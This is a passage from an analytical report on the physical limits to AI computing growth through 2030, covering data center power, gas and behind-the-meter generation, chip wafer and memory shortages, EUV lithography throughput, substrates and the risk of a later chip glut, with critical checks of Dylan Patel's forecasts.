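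Patel also believed that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train models across sites, and cited more than $10 billion of contracts with fiber companies. The contracts are good evidence of Microsoft's intentions, but Patel could not say how much efficiency the companies would lose by splitting up the training. He forecast that a single site would reach a gigawatt in 2026. He was nearly right about the size, but he expected the site to be Microsoft's, and xAI came closest.

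By March 2026, Patel thought chips were the limit again and that power in the United States would not be. Only three companies make the large combined-cycle gas turbines that generate electricity most efficiently, but he listed many substitutes:

- smaller turbines adapted from aircraft engines
- piston engines of the kind used in trucks and ships
- fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it
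- solar panels or wind turbines with batteries

Patel expected each of these to supply tens of gigawatts, and all of them together to supply hundreds. He thought that by the end of the decade about half of new data center capacity would run on behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the site instead of drawn from the public grid.

He also argued that much of the grid sits idle most of the time. Utilities build for the hottest days of summer, when demand is 10 to 20 percent above average. If batteries and rarely used power plants covered those peaks, he said, data centers could use about 20 percent of the roughly one-terawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts.

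That figure looks optimistic. Epoch AI cited research by Norris and colleagues (2025) that found room for 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Three months after the interview, Patel and colleagues wrote in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) that flexible data centers could free "tens of GWs", but they were cautious about even that in the near term because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. Patel had also said in March that the regulation would not be easy.

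### Can AI companies afford expensive power?

Patel's argument depends on AI companies being willing to pay for less efficient generators. He estimated that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50. The 2024 example supports his estimate, since an H100 in that cluster uses 11.5 cents of electricity an hour, and doubling the price would bring the total to just over $1.51.

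The result is similar when calculated from the cost of the generators. Patel said they could cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. If each H100 needs about 2 kilowatts of generating equipment, including spare capacity, the extra cost is about $4,000 per H100, or 9 cents an hour over five years, before interest.

In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues went much further, claiming that an AI company could earn back the cost of a power plant for an off-grid data center in 20 days. They put that cost at about $5 billion for 1 gigawatt of IT capacity, and assumed the gigawatt would bring in $100 billion a year at margins above 90 percent. In March, Patel's own estimates for Anthropic had implied $60 billion of yearly revenue from four gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the plant would cost four months of revenue, and the company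 would still have to pay for the chips. The company could afford expensive power at either level of revenue, but the 20-day claim assumes unusually high profits.

Patel concluded that orbital data centers would not solve the main problem of this decade, the shortage of chips. They would save on electricity, which is a small part of the cost. Testing accelerators on Earth, taking them apart and launching them could also waste six months of a five-year working life. About 15 percent of newly installed Blackwells already need servicing or replacement.

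### Orders and operating plants

Using SemiAnalysis's model, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that the US grid was already close to its limit and that by 2027 it would have no spare generating capacity after covering peak demand and the reserves that regulators require. They expected developers to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas generation in each of 2026 and 2027, partly because the wait for turbines and their transformers had grown from about 18 months to three or four years. They forecast that behind-the-meter plants would power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

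In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for behind-the-meter equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts had risen from 12 to 22 in a year. This supports Patel's view that buyers can find substitutes for large turbines. But in March he had spoken of "hundreds of gigawatts of orders", a figure that either used a much looser definition of orders or was too high. The September count left out hundreds of gigawatts of announcements that SemiAnalysis considered speculative.

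Much less capacity is running. Holbrook and colleagues expected behind-the-meter plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US data center IT capacity by the end of 2026. Later in the same article, they wrote that 3 gigawatts was "already running", so it is unclear how much more they expected to start running in the last months of the year.

The two figures also differ in what they measure, since the 75 gigawatts is generator capacity and the 3 gigawatts is IT capacity. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County needs more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or at least 2.1 gigawatts of generators, for 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity. At that ratio, the equipment on order could support about 50 gigawatts of computing, and 3 gigawatts is about 6 percent of that. The low share isn't a sign of failure, because buyers placed more than 25 percent of the orders in a single recent quarter, but nearly all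 of the capacity still has to be permitted, built and tested.

Air permits are often the first obstacle. Under US federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally faces a full review, and the limit is lower in areas with poor air quality. Even with good emission controls, a plant running constantly at about 260 megawatts would emit 250 tons a year. A gigawatt campus powered by gas therefore needs cleaner equipment, strict limits on how much the plant runs, or time for the full review.

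Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a 1.3-gigawatt site for OpenAI, shows how this can go wrong. The developer split its turbines into two plants and asked for an emissions cap on one of them 1.1 tons below the federal threshold. State officials said caps that close to the threshold were not practically enforceable, and the developer lowered both to 245 tons. After about 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit around 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit process anyway, and on September 1 it refused to lift the pause. The pipeline meant to supply the site had also missed its August deadline, and SemiAnalysis did not expect gas before April or May 2027.

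Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" in March, although he expected higher wages and factory-built sections to solve it in time. SemiAnalysis estimated that the data center buildout would be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Factory assembly can cut work at the site by about 63 percent, but some jobs can't be moved to a factory. Piston engines don't require boilermakers, who are scarce, but they do require electricians, whom the data center next door also needs.

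Running a data center without the grid is difficult too. At xAI's first Colossus site, the GPUs' power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth out the swings.

In November 2026, the IEA again raised concern about the grid, warning that data centers could double their electricity use by 2030 and strain power networks (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency said that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging were limiting growth. Behind-the-meter plants let a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they also need transformers and switchgear, and often have to compete for them with the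 data centers they are meant to supply.

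## 2026: wafers, memory and the lithography forecast for 2030

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis on March 12, 2026, Chiam and colleagues described a shortage of both processors and memory. They argued that cloud companies would have spent even more than they planned that year if they could have found enough of both.

The processor shortage arose largely because many AI chips needed TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, at once. Since 2023, TSMC had used N3 mostly for phone and PC chips. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and a growing number of Google's TPUs all needed it, along with AMD's accelerators and the CPUs and network chips in Rubin servers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

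TSMC had not prepared for this. Its yearly capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began, and by 2026 it was short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Cleanrooms have to be finished before machines can go in, so Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years. They expected it to run its N3 lines above rated capacity in the meantime, and it was already moving some production steps to other factories. LaPedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quoted an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who said TSMC was also converting some 28-nanometer capacity in Taiwan to N3.

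TSMC could also take wafers from phone makers, but even a severe cut in phone production would give AI companies only modest relief. Phone makers were due to get about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of these would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were available. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 N3 wafers, so the diverted wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts, a tenth of what he expected the United States to add that year.

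### Why memory ran short

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Meanwhile, AI companies developed reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Longer text requires a larger KV cache, and therefore more memory. According to Patel, SemiAnalysis had been pointing this out since 2024, but memory prices took a year to reflect it, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Their factories take two years to build, so he expected little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028.

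HBM was taking up most of the new DRAM wafer capacity, and the amount needed for each accelerator was growing. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Ordinary memory became so scarce that its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM sold under existing contracts. Memory makers therefore had less reason to move wafers to HBM, and accelerator companies would probably have to pay more for HBM in their next contracts.

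Later prices support the forecast of a worsening shortage. Patel said in an interview that memory prices had already risen fourfold and would rise another two to three times (Zhang Yaqi, 2026, *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*). By November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the increase at six to seven times and said that buyers might not get supply even at that price (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron's first new factory in Idaho won't start processing wafers until about mid-2027.

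### How far will phone sales fall?

Expensive memory also makes phones more expensive. Patel gave the example of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory. That memory used to cost Apple about $50 and would cost about $150 at $12 a gigabyte. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins to absorb such an increase.

Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall 10 to 15 percent in 2026. A day later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that smartphone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million, a fall of 27 percent, and then to 500 or 600 million in 2027. He cited his analysts' finding that the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range phones. Chiam and colleagues expected a decline in the low double digits for smartphones alone, so the difference in products covered explains little of the gap between the two forecasts.

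The size of the fall affects how much memory AI companies can get. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent cut in consumer devices would free about 3 percent of the world's DRAM, and a 25 percent cut about 7 percent. They noted that 7 percent equals nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs three to four times more wafers per bit than other DRAM, so the freed wafers could supply only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. Patel also expected the deepest cuts in cheap phones, which contain less memory. Full-year shipments won't be known until early 2027, so it is too early to say which forecast was closer.

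### The lithography forecast

Patel expected EUV tools to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, once new cleanrooms had opened. These machines shine extreme-ultraviolet light onto a wafer in the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil. Each lithography pass exposes the whole wafer to one pattern, and an N3 wafer goes through about 70 passes, about 20 of which need EUV. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV tools, which cost $300 million to $400 million each.

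From these facts Patel estimated how much AI computing the world could add each year by 2030:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N3 passes for 1 gigawatt of Rubin chips | 55,000 wafers × 20 | 1.1 million |
| All EUV passes, including memory and N5 | Patel's estimate | about 2 million |
| Passes per tool per year | 75 wafers an hour × 0.9 × 8,760 hours | about 591,000 |
| Tools needed per gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounded to 3.5 |
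| Yearly limit with 700 tools | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts |

The 0.9 is the share of time a tool is running. The 700 tools are the 250 to 300 chipmakers already had, plus about 430 that Patel expected ASML to ship from 2026 through 2030.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. That is about a quarter of the limit. Patel thought this share was reasonable because he expected OpenAI to get a similar share of Blackwell GPUs in 2026. But he thought Anthropic and Google would each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year. Together, the four would need about 256 gigawatts a year, and phones, computers and ordinary servers need EUV tools too.

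Patel didn't itemize the 0.9 million passes for memory and N5. A gigawatt needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers and 6,000 N5 wafers, so his total implies between four and five passes per DRAM wafer, even if N5 needs as many passes as N3. If each DRAM wafer needed only two, a gigawatt would need about 2.6 tools, and 700 tools could support about 265 gigawatts. Patel also counted the tools that ASML would ship during 2030 as if they had worked all year. Counting them for half the year lowers his limit to about 186 gigawatts.

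### Why ASML can't expand quickly

An EUV tool has four main parts, and Patel described why each is hard to make in larger numbers. The light source, from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, hits each tiny droplet of tin with a laser three times to make it give off light. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which include about 18 mirrors per tool, each with many extremely thin and nearly perfect layers. One stage holds the mask and another holds the wafer. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the force of gravity, yet successive patterns have to line up to within about 3 nanometers.

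ASML builds each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, and their skills take a long time to learn.

He also thought suppliers didn't want to expand fast enough. The AI labs know how much computing they need, he said, but Nvidia plans for slightly less, and each company further up the supply chain plans for even less. About $1.2 billion of EUV tools can make the chips for a $50 billion data center, so AI companies could easily pay ASML more. But ASML has never raised its prices by more than its tools have improved.

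This second reason weakened within four months. In July, ASML (2026) said it would make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned 30 percent more for 2027, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converted these plans to 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had expected about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 by the end of the decade, so ASML might reach his 2030 figure two years early. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML hoped to increase production without building new cleanrooms.

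Even so, demand was growing faster. In October, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). The TD Cowen analyst estimated that TSMC would get 38 tools in 2027 but wanted about 45. By Patel's figures, making TSMC's share of the chips for a gigawatt takes about two tools, so seven more would let it make processors for another 3 or 4 gigawatts a year. Lithography may therefore become a serious constraint slightly earlier than he predicted, although ASML is expanding faster than he expected.

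### How fast does an EUV tool work?

The forecast depends much more on the speed of the tools than on their number. Doubling their speed would double Patel's limit. If ASML instead shipped 110 tools a year from 2028 through 2030, chipmakers would have 730 to 780 tools, which would raise the limit only to between 209 and 223 gigawatts.

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is far below ASML's published rates. ASML specified at least 135 an hour for a model it introduced in 2019, and ASML (2023) demonstrated 185 on its successor. An ASML executive gave the current rate as 220 and expected about 330 by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). Putting these rates into Patel's calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives:

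| Wafers per hour | Tools per gigawatt | Yearly limit with 700 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 207 gigawatts |
| 135 (2019 specification) | 1.9 | 373 gigawatts |
| 150 (twice Patel's rate) | 1.7 | 414 gigawatts |
| 220 (current specification) | 1.2 | 607 gigawatts |
| 330 (ASML's goal for 2030) | 0.8 | 911 gigawatts |

The higher limits are probably too generous. The published rates for the older models assume a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimeter, and the finest patterns often need more. The 2019 model could handle 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20, but only 135 at 30. If loading and moving a wafer takes a fixed time and exposure time grows in proportion to the dose, that model would slow to 75 an hour at a dose of about 69. Patel's figure could therefore be realistic for a mix of old and new tools working on difficult layers. But he didn't explain how he chose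 it, and an error in it could easily double the limit.

He also said that, for simplicity, he was ignoring future improvements in the tools, which is a large omission for a forecast that runs to 2030. ASML has shown that its light source can run at 1,000 watts instead of 600, and it plans to use the extra power to reach 330 wafers an hour. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reported that the rate should eventually reach 400 to 500. If the whole fleet became 50 percent faster, as ASML plans for its newest tools, Patel's 200 gigawatts would become 300. Many older tools won't get the full improvement, so the real gain should be smaller.

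### More computing from each gigawatt

Companies keep getting more out of each chip, so a limit in gigawatts does not set a limit on what AI can do. Patel said that an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, even though GPT-5.4 is a much better model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year.

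Some of the gains come from designing chips, networks and models together, which the title of Patel's interview with Sequoia calls "AI's Real 100x". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said Blackwell runs the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation when each user receives 100 tokens a second. A Blackwell GPU contains two large dies instead of one, so the gain per square millimeter of silicon is closer to tenfold. That gain needed no better lithography, because both generations of chip are made with the same generation of manufacturing process.

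These gains won't necessarily end the shortage. People use models more as they get cheaper and better, and an AI lab that wants to get ahead still needs more chips than its rivals have.

### Could older factories fill the gap?

Dwarkesh Patel suggested making accelerators in TSMC's older 7-nanometer factories, which can work without EUV. He pointed out that the A100, a 7-nanometer chip, performs about a third as many 16-bit calculations per second as the Blackwell-generation B100. If 7-nanometer wafers are about as plentiful as N3 wafers, they might supply enough chips for another 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing capacity.

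Dylan Patel replied that comparing raw computing speed understates the difference, because large models run on many chips. DeepSeek used 160 GPUs to serve its model. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. An older process fits fewer computing units on each chip, so a model needs more chips and its data crosses the slow links more often.

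Patel used the 20-fold gap between Blackwell and the H100's generation to show how much these links matter. But both come from the same manufacturing generation, so the gap is also evidence that better networks and packaging can achieve a lot without smaller transistors. Patel accepted that engineers could bring some of these improvements to 7-nanometer chips, and that companies might use the old factories if they became desperate enough. A stronger objection to using old factories is that their accelerators would still need HBM, and by Patel's figures, memory accounts for well over a third of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of capacity.

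Dwarkesh Patel also pointed out that people had predicted firm limits before, and companies had found ways around them. When the grid was too slow, for example, they generated their own power. Dylan Patel answered that power plants and data centers have much simpler supply chains. He was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, while only one company makes EUV tools. He thought a simple replacement for EUV by 2030 was very unlikely. Some companies are trying to produce suitable light with particle accelerators, but those are huge and complicated.

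He was more hopeful about 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically and would produce many more bits from each EUV pass. Memory makers plan to introduce it around the end of the decade, too late to change the 2030 forecast much.

### Could there be too many chips by 2028?

The analyst Jay Goldberg expects the shortage to turn into a glut. In a September 2026 podcast debate, summarized by Bao Yilong in *AI瓶颈大辩论*, he argued that every semiconductor boom of the past 50 years had ended in overcapacity. TSMC was working on nearly 20 new factories and packaging plants, and Micron on seven memory factories. Goldberg expected the new factories to open together in 2028 and force prices down. He also warned that customers order the same chips from several suppliers during a shortage, then cancel the extra orders when deliveries speed up.

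Ben Bajarin, the other analyst in the debate, expected 2027 to be the tightest year and thought demand would still exceed supply by 5 to 10 percent in 2028. AI models were handling more video, audio and long reasoning, and he thought this would use up the new capacity. He also argued that slow construction prevents the kind of overbuilding that followed earlier booms in railways and mobile networks.

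Double ordering could distort Patel's forecast as well. A chipmaker can't order EUV tools from a second supplier, but if a customer reserves the same capacity at both TSMC and Samsung, both may order tools to serve it. ASML's long order book is therefore weaker evidence of lasting demand than it seems. Patel acknowledged in October 2026 that companies had placed double or triple orders in past booms and had often built too much. He thought lenders were now limiting expansion, because smaller cloud companies struggled to borrow without a long-term commitment from a large customer. SemiAnalysis moved closer to Goldberg's view in November, when it cut its spending forecasts, although lower spending doesn't necessarily mean a glut.

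### Substrates in October 2026

Patel made the remark about double orders on October 23, at the annual conference of the Chinese American Semiconductor Professional Association. On the same panel, he gave the warning about substrates that Li reported and said that memory was limiting expansion. SemiAnalysis lists the event among its past appearances but provides no recording or quotations, so the evidence that he emphasized substrates is Li's paraphrase.

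Other reports make the claim credible. In September, *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) described a supply shortage caused by rising demand and larger accelerator packages. Four days after the conference, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported that Nvidia was committing billions of dollars to expand its suppliers' capacity in substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reported that AMD was also investing in its suppliers' capacity.

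In his March forecast, Patel named logic, memory and power as the three big bottlenecks and did not include substrates. A factory for advanced substrates takes two to three years to build and qualify, about as long as a chip factory. The capacity Nvidia is paying for will arrive from 2027 through 2028, so substrates could stay scarce until about when Patel expects lithography to become the limit.
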